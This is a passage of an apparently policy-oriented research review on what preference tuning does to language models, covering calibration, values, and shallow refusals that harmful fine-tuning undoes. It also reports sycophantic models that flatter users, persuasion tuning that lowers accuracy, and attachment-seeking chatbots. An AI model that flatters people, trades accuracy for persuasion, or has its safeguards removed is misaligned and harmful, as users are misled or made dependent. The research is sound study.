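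Replacing human raters with an AI judge might not solve the problem. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly the model favors predictable writing when judging. Choosing a less heavily tuned judge would therefore probably help little.

### Similar answers from different models

If many assistants give the same few answers, switching between them will not restore variety. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. Two models from the same company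 produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two sensible answers to one prompt will be far more alike than answers to unrelated prompts. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs scoring above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

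Nobody knows how the variety of the models' writing compares with that of human writing. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected most submissions were AI-written.

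Neither team compared models before and after preference tuning. Shared pretraining data, or training on one another's output, could also make models alike. There is strong evidence that preference tuning can make one model's answers less varied, but little evidence yet that it makes different companies' models more alike.

### Truthfulness, stereotypes and privacy

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested three Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and Llama 7B before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after either RLHF or DPO. All the fine-tuning used one dataset, hh-rlhf, the Anthropic comparisons also used in the research on sycophancy. The table gives average changes from the untuned models, as relative percentages except in the ethics row.

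| Aspect | Test | Change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Completing provocative sentences | Negligible | – |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | +150% | SFT |
| Ethics | Failing to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (RLHF) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then RLHF or DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions about misconceptions | −25% | SFT |
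| Privacy | Revealing details the user had asked it to protect | +12% | RLHF or DPO |

The improvement on the ethics test is the one clear benefit, but it may have the same cause as the worst harm, the rise in agreement with stereotypes. The stereotype test contained only biased statements, so "yes, I agree" was always the wrong answer, while the ethics test contained only wrong actions, so "yes, this is against morality" was always the right one. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would do worse on the first test and better on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the rise in agreement with stereotypes. Adding unbiased statements and harmless actions would have shown whether the models had learned anything about ethics.

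The privacy test is also hard to interpret because the same user who told the model a personal detail, and stressed that it was private, then asked for it back. A model that complied was following the user's latest instruction, which does not show that it would reveal the detail to somebody else.

The fall in truthfulness is harder to explain away, but it is not universal. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in 2022, it reported that the score on the same collection of questions, TruthfulQA, doubled from 0.206 after SFT to 0.413 after RLHF. However, RLHF also raised the rate of invented information on prompts from OpenAI's customers, from 0.078 after SFT to 0.172, although GPT-3's rate was higher than both at 0.414.

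Li and colleagues' results are good evidence that general preference data does not automatically make a model trustworthy, but weak evidence about the size of these effects in current products, because the models were small and all learned from a single dataset published in 2022. SFT caused most of the worsening in stereotypes and truthfulness, but it used the answers raters had preferred, so their choices could still have contributed.

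### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI did not publish a figure for the SFT stage, so the comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from RLHF.

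Zhang and colleagues' formula suggests one way that preference tuning could contribute to overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives one of two options a probability of 70%. Tuning with γ = 2 raises that to 84%, but the model still picks the same option and is still right only 70% of the time. If this were the whole problem, a developer could fix it by raising the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, reported that a temperature adjustment repaired much of the miscalibration in an RLHF model.

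Adjusting the temperature does not correct the confidence a model states in its answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng, Huang and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour answers that express high confidence, regardless of quality. Their changes to the reward reduced the overconfidence, so RLHF does not inevitably cause it.

Lost variety can also hide uncertainty. Some tools ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tests this on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, using ten answers to each of 200 questions. The number of questions on which all ten answers fell into a single group rose from zero for the base model to three after SFT and eight (4%) after DPO. The share was 28.5% for a finished Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, but that model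 differs from Zephyr in too many ways to show what caused the higher rate.

The paper names DPO as the main cause, but the average number of answer groups fell by almost the same amount at each of the two stages, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. The method also grouped answers by shared words, so two wordings of the same answer could count as disagreement. The evidence that post-training can make models overconfident is fairly strong, but how much of that overconfidence comes from preference tuning is still uncertain.

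### Political and moral values

Perez and colleagues found that additional RLHF had little effect on sycophancy, but that models with more RLHF steps expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration. Those were one company's models from 2022, and later work points more towards SFT. In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that SFT generally set the values they expressed, while preference tuning rarely changed them much. When the researchers used preference data they had built to favour particular values, the outcome also depended on the tuning algorithm.

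Planting a bias in the preference data gives a cleaner test. *BA-DPO* (2026) used answers signed with names associated with different genders or races. The reference model used each group of names equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from preference tuning. Simulated raters favoured some groups by a known amount, and DPO passed their bias on to the model in every setting tested. An adjusted version of DPO removed most of it. The experiment shows that preference tuning can transmit a prejudice that raters share, but it does not measure the prejudice of real raters.

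Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and its values come from that model as well as from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten open reward models. Those built on Llama favoured language about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured language about communion, such as warmth and relationships. The difference persisted when the team trained both kinds on identical preference data. Rules on who the raters are would therefore only partly control what a reward model favours.

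Preference tuning may also reduce the range of views a model expresses. On prompts about contested topics, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Think model's answers were 78% less varied in meaning than the base model's. Its answers still contradicted one another, which could mean that it expressed several viewpoints or was inconsistent. The Instruct model's answers contradicted one another less. SFT accounts for much of the change, as it does for changes in variety generally, so the evidence does not support attributing a political slant or a narrower range of opinion to preference tuning alone.

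### Whose judgements the model learns

Those contested prompts came from PRISM, a dataset that records much more about its raters than most others do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who described their backgrounds and values and then rated replies from 21 models in about 8,000 conversations. Researchers can therefore compare preferences between groups, which they cannot do when a dataset records only the winning answer. The participants were recruited online and most wrote in English, so even this pool does not represent everyone affected by a chatbot.

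The role of raters affects how a developer should choose them, including whether they should be representative, and how it should treat their disagreements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, in which case the developer has reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

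| Role | Suitable raters | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Mostly error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample | Real differences to record |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | A dispute to settle fairly |

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers, which fits the extension model, so it would be wrong to describe the result as the public's choice. A random sample of the public would also be poorly suited to checking medical claims. Coyne recommends splitting the task, so that a developer might ask experts whether an answer is true and a representative group whether it is offensive.

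Authority is the hardest role to defend. Coyne argues that being hired does not give a single rater authority, but that a representative group could have some if the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. One objection is that the developer still chooses the questions and how votes are counted. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. The comparison works only if the developer keeps its distance too, which outsiders cannot check unless it publishes the arrangement.

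Even a perfectly representative group of raters does not guarantee representative answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer one side's framing of a contested question, 40% prefer the other's, and the reference model uses each half the time. A reward model that captured this split exactly would lead the tuned model to use the majority's framing 60% of the time at η = 1 and 84% at η = 4. If the developer kept only the majority verdict on each pair, the reward model would learn a larger reward gap between the two framings, and the minority's framing could almost disappear. A rule requiring representative raters would also have to cover how the developer combines their votes and how strongly it trains on the result.

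## How deeply preference tuning changes a model

The same change in a model's answers could come from different changes inside it. Preference tuning might mainly select a style the model already learned in pretraining, or it might change how the model works out its answers. This matters to a regulator because if tuning mainly selects a style, its effects may be easier to get around and undo.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

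In *LIMA* (2023), Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions with only 1,000 examples. They proposed that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches them which formats to use when responding to people. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here covers SFT as well as preference tuning.

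Critics answered with results such as those in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), where accuracy kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, along a power law. If the model already had the ability, they argued, a few examples should have been enough. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the dispute on undefined terms such as "knowledge". They propose measuring

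C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's weights, or a prompt. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model makes C small for many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program. Nobody can compute C exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on C. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of a photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions.

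The same experiments also show that post-training has a considerable effect. Reaching a model's best performance typically took megabytes or gigabytes of information after pretraining alone, but far less after post-training. Even a small amount of information can have a large effect on behaviour, since a single bit can decide whether a model answers or refuses.

### Comparing models token by token

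Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the token choices of tuned and base models. They took answers from a tuned model and, at each token, gave the base model the same question and the answer up to that point. They then checked how highly the base model ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

Over 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that shifted most mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". Factual words, such as the name and weight of a dog breed, usually ranked first in both models. The two models' predictions also became more similar later in the answer. With three example answers and a system prompt, but no further training, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their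 tuned versions on the study's own benchmark.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are. The base model was continuing an answer that the tuned model had begun, and it might not have written most of that answer on its own. An 8% difference is also about 24 tokens in a 300-token answer, and a single word such as "cannot" can determine the rest of the answer.

A single token can affect correctness too. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou (2026) located the first meaningful disagreement between base and tuned models on school mathematics problems, forced either the base model's token or the tuned model's, and let the tuned model finish. Llama 3.1 Instruct answered correctly 74.9% of the time after the tuned model's token and 71.7% after the base model's. For Tülu 3, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4%.

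The comparison also provides little evidence about preference tuning in particular. Lin and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter tuned models with their base models. Two of the three had been through SFT only, and they showed about as few changes as the third.

### Refusals that rest on the first few words

The evidence for a shallow effect is strongest for refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The rate for the Gemma 7B base model fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have evidently learned that a reply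 that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so training only needs to supply the opening.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested whether training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer by measuring the KL divergence between tuned and base models at each token of a harmful answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, so if an answer gets past its opening without a refusal, the tuned model behaves much more like the base model.

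Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to what training rewards. People who write SFT examples rarely write a harmful answer that turns into a refusal halfway through. In RLHF, once nearly all of the model's answers to harmful requests open with a refusal, training almost never samples the middle of a harmful answer and so can rarely penalise it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this argument that covers SFT and DPO, in which the training signal stays concentrated on the early tokens through repeated updates.

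Other training methods also affect later parts of the answer. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence at later tokens and often made the models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that they differ greatly from the base model throughout answers to harmful prompts but only slightly on general prompts.

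Even where refusals are shallow, the model's internal state may contain information about harmfulness that its output does not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful answers became easier to distinguish from harmless ones by the model's internal state as the answers got longer.

### Toxic text bypassed

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changed inside GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They first trained a linear probe to detect toxic text from the model's internal activity, then used it to find 128 components in the weights that make toxic words more likely when active. They then ran DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.

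After DPO, the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the model's toxic components had hardly changed. Tiny adjustments across many earlier layers had together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those components less. When the researchers made seven of the components easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458. They suggested that the KL penalty kept the adjustments small and spread them across layers, but did not test this.

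Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, revised this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, then set only the toxic components in each untuned model to their post-DPO activity levels. This should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity if quieter toxic components were the whole explanation, but it reproduced only 2.5% to 24%. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO cut the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while changing the 256 most toxic components alone cut it only to 0.488.

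The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. DPO weakened many components that promote toxic text and strengthened many that suppress it. Slightly more than half of all components moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. The later work is consistent with the finding that DPO barely alters the weights, but it undermines the idea that only a few components are responsible for the effect. An inspector who checked only a short list of components could not confirm that DPO had made a model safe.

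Both experiments are simpler than commercial tuning. The preference pairs were machine-generated, differed mainly in toxicity, and were not rated by people. DPO was also applied directly to a base model, without SFT first.

### Evidence of deeper change

Studies of whole post-training pipelines find that some internal mechanisms survive and others change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The places where the models stored facts were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher for Llama. The internal direction that separates true statements from false ones was also very similar, but the direction associated with refusal was not. Knowledge representations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but copying them the other way often failed, so post-training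 had added some that the base model could not use.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched Gemma 2 2B for concepts specific to the chat version. They found several related to refusal, and one that became active when the user stated something false. About 40% of the chat-specific concepts were active mainly on the tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An earlier version of the method had wrongly labelled many concepts shared with the base model as chat-specific. Even the improved version cannot settle the dispute over how deeply tuning changes a model, because it cannot distinguish a concept learned during tuning from an old one that the model now uses in different circumstances.

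Zhou tested more directly whether tuning makes only a shallow change to an otherwise unchanged model. If it did, the tuned model's late layers should work just as well with the base model's early layers. In five pairs of base and tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised the log-odds of the tuned model's preferred token by 2.44 when the early layers were also tuned, but by only 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes earlier in the network.

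By contrast, in OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers worked about as well on the base model's early layers (3.43) as on their own (3.28). Across Tülu 3's checkpoints, the late layers' dependence on their own early layers was smallest after SFT and larger after the later stages, but Zhou cautions against estimating how much each later stage contributed to the increase.

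*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) separates what a model represents from how it uses that information. In one test, models judged negated statements, such as a claim that a city is not in a certain country. A probe could read the right answer from every base model's internal activity, but several of the models answered badly. One of them, Apertus, ranked false statements above true ones until SFT corrected this. In another test, models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and post-training made their answers worse on average.

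The table shows results for OLMo 2 7B. Sensitivity is zero when a model performs at chance and negative when it ranks the cases the wrong way round. The last row comes from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026).

| Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, negated statements | 0.80 | 3.36 | – | 3.10 |
| Sensitivity, who wrote a textbook summary | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.44 |
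| Failures to recall information from the prompt, out of 400 | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |

Nearly all the change came with SFT, though there were exceptions, such as an Olmo 3 model whose sensitivity on short chat messages fell from −0.09 to −0.30 during DPO. Still, most of the evidence that post-training changes a model deeply doesn't show that preference tuning does.

Laubrock also built hybrid models by combining layers from Apertus before and after SFT. Replacing just the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with those from the SFT version was enough to remove its ability to judge the textbook summaries. Some hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so the method locates the change only roughly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a change confined to the last layers, even though the model's representation of the text changed little. The superficial alignment hypothesis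 is therefore better supported as a claim about models' knowledge than about how they produce answers.

Most of these studies compare one base model with one tuned version, so chance differences between training runs are a problem here too. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) added controls for these differences and for the base model's own properties, and found that one apparent sign of reinforcement learning was already present in the base model.

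### How long tuned behaviour lasts

Further training can weaken or remove what tuning added, intentionally or not. Qi and colleagues found that a very short run of harmful fine-tuning raised a chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and that it changed the first few tokens of the answers most. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews evidence that harmless, general-purpose data can also partly remove safety behaviour. Such data may weaken resistance to sycophancy too, as it did after long fine-tuning on benign instructions in earlier work cited by *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

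*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that this fragility is general. In its experiments, training a model back towards an earlier state was consistently easier than training it forward. Tuned models also quickly reverted towards their pretraining behaviour when later training opposed the tuning.

Some effects of post-training are more durable. Values set in SFT usually survive preference tuning, which *Value Drifts* attributes to the data. In widely used datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. When the two answers differed more, preference tuning could override the values set in SFT. How long a behaviour lasts therefore depends partly on whether later training favours a different one.

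### What depth means for rules

A shallow change can still help people who use the model as released. If a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, ordinary users benefit even if the refusal depends on two words. Depth matters more when someone tries to get around the behaviour, a conversation takes an unusual course, or someone retrains the model.

A method rule requiring safety tuning would therefore guarantee less than it appears to. A developer could comply with training that affected little beyond the opening of each answer, and the model could still pass a test made up of single harmful requests. An outcome rule could demand more by requiring tests of whether a model recovers after starting a harmful answer. Requiring a minimum KL divergence at later tokens would be a poor substitute, because a model can change at those tokens without becoming safer.

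Test results at release may also not apply to later versions of a model, because anyone can train a modified copy if the developer publishes the weights. Qi and colleagues reduced the damage from later fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the first few tokens of a response. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers could apply that limit, but it could not impose it on someone who had downloaded the weights.

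Retesting modified copies would help only if the tests matched how people use the copies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which fine-tuning had made a model misbehave. After further safety training on chat prompts, the model did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

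## From model behaviour to harm to people

Preference tuning can change a model without harming anyone who uses it. Longer answers with bold headings are among its most familiar effects, and they take only a few more seconds to read. To justify a rule, a regulator therefore needs evidence of effects on people as well as on the model. Many experiments measure attitudes, such as how sure people feel that they are right, but fewer measure behaviour or health, including loneliness.

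What the researchers varied also matters. An experiment that gives people more or less time with a chatbot cannot show that its flattery caused any harm, and one that prompts a chatbot to flatter cannot show that a developer's tuning would have the same effect.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' conduct 49% more often than people did. The study used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum that votes on who is at fault in a dispute, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts. In one case quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called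 the intention to clean up "commendable".

The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points. People endorsed the user's conduct in 39% of the advice requests. The models did so in about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, so they cover only 885 of the typical model's 3,027 advice replies. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the excluded replies in different ways.

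The Reddit result is harder to interpret because the test alone cannot distinguish flattery from poor judgement. The team kept only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero by design. The models sided with the author 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would have.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then measured the effect of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The table gives the difference, on seven-point scales, between people who received approval and those who received disapproval.

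| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Neither the reply's tone nor whether it was labelled as written by an AI changed these judgements significantly. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so a rule that only required labelling AI replies would probably not help.

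The experiments had no neutral condition, so it is hard to tell from them what the effects would be in ordinary use. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed GPT-4o in the live chats to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The 1.04 points are therefore the difference between the effects of a supportive model and a critical one, and the critical model may account for much of it. However, the researchers also found that readers often took neutral replies as approval.

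Less willingness to apologise is not always harmful either. The live chats concerned ambiguous disputes, and nobody heard the other side. If the participant was at fault, the harm would fall on the other person in the dispute, who had not used the chatbot. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later set of five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. One study lasted three weeks and included a group without AI. The effect in the title is a change in how people feel about human company. This change could lead them to avoid other people, but it is not itself the loss of a friendship.

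Cheng and colleagues also found that participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, after the live chats, were 13% more willing to use the model again. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, the model could learn to give the kind of replies that had made people less willing to apologise. The team did not test this by training a model on the ratings.

### Confidence without discovery

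Agreement can mislead people even if every statement in a conversation is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this first for an ideal reasoner, who starts with some evidence d₀, forms a guess h* and shares it with a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and supply examples from the real process, and with enough of them the reasoner would settle on the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies an example d₁ that one would expect if the guess were right. If the reasoner mistakes it for independent evidence, then for any hypothesis h

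average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average is over many such reasoners. They learn nothing as a group, but each one tends to become more certain of the original guess after seeing repeated examples.

Suppose people consider two rules for number triples equally likely, "any even numbers" and "even numbers rising by two", and that one in ten even triples rises by two. Someone who guesses the narrower rule receives 8-10-12 and becomes 91% sure of it. Someone who guesses the broader rule usually receives a triple such as 2-8-14, which eliminates the narrower rule. The average belief in the narrower rule is still 50%, although most people are now confident about which rule is correct.

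The experiment used a similar puzzle with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence, then did the same for two more triples from the chatbot. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule | Change in confidence, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
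| Enthusiastic praise | 11.8% | – |
| Examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did no better than people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. The fivefold gap between random examples and the default comes from an exploratory comparison. Among the preregistered comparisons, people using the default did 8.2 points worse than people given contradicting examples, a difference that was only just significant on a one-sided test. The difference in discovery between fitting and contradicting examples was not significant. The effects on confidence were much clearer, although 16.1% of the group given random examples gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses.

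Batista and Griffiths list RLHF as one of four possible causes of the default behaviour, but do not trace the behaviour to training. Another possible cause is that the model treats a request for help as a request to verify the guess. They also caution that a number puzzle has low stakes, so people might respond differently when a chatbot confirms a belief about their health or their marriage.

### Training a model to persuade

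In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (final version in *Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied post-training and measured its effect on people in the same experiment. Across three studies, 76,977 UK adults took part and 19 models argued for set positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement with each position on a 100-point scale and compared participants with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

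They tried two methods on open Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The first was SFT on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. For the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This is best-of-n with persuasion as the reward, so it left the language model itself unchanged.

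Selection by the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. SFT had no significant effect on persuasion (+0.26) but raised accuracy by 4.89 points. With the reward model, the smaller Llama's effect on opinion rose from about 6 to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less from selection, which made no difference in one study (−0.08) and added 0.80 points in the next.

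Conversations changed more minds when they contained more checkable claims, and methods that increased the number of claims often made those claims less accurate. But the inaccuracy does not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, but they could not see what the company had changed. Comparing finished products is the weakest of the designs for showing cause.

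A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion. A changed opinion is not necessarily a harm, since good arguments also change minds. The loss of accuracy is easier to count as a harm. The study did not measure votes or other political acts, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain such demanding conversations outside a paid survey.

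### Weeks of use

Four-week trials can detect effects that build up slowly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, MIT and OpenAI, 2025) describes one such trial, in which researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

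The differences between groups were small. With time of use held constant, people in the two voice groups ended slightly less lonely than those who typed (coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who discussed personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their topics freely. However, the voice groups used the chatbot for longer than those who typed, so holding time constant adjusts for an effect of the random assignment, which can distort the comparison.

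The trial also found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a bad month could still have increased both loneliness and chatbot use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

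Hannah Rose Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied the model's behaviour more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They generated pairs of answers in which the preferred one was relationship-seeking, for example through simulated emotion or the model's talk about itself, and the rejected one was distant. Using a method adapted from DPO, they trained a steering vector on these pairs, which is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it runs. Multiplying the vector by a value between −1 and 1 made Llama 3.1 70B more distant or more relationship-seeking without changing its weights. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

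The relationship-seeking versions increased attachment. Their users were sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points out of 100) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points) than people who used the distant versions. Moderate versions had the strongest effects, and the most extreme one put people off. About 23% of all participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person fits this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. They treat the pattern as a possible sign of dependence, not a clinical diagnosis.

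The same trial found that relationship-seeking had no effect on emotional or social health. Emotional health changed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). A change of 0.05 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects over four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions were no more helpful than the distant ones. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on health either.

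The one behavioural measure was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end, and 44% did. The average rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and distant versions, partly because many users of the most distant version also said goodbye. The topic did affect health slightly. People assigned to emotional and personal topics ended 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than people who debated government policy.

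The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. If developers collect preferences from raters who judge a single conversation, those raters would see the larger advantage, and a model trained on their judgements would be optimised for an appeal that mostly fades.

Neither four-week trial compared daily chatbot users with people randomly assigned to go without. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) noted in August that such comparisons were rare. In November, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reported a trial in which 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 for one day. Loneliness fell further in the 14-day group (a coefficient of −0.099, p = 0.028), and social interaction increased. Participants knew which group they were in, which can affect self-reported feelings. They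 also gave up every use of AI, so the result cannot show whether flattery, time spent or something else was responsible.

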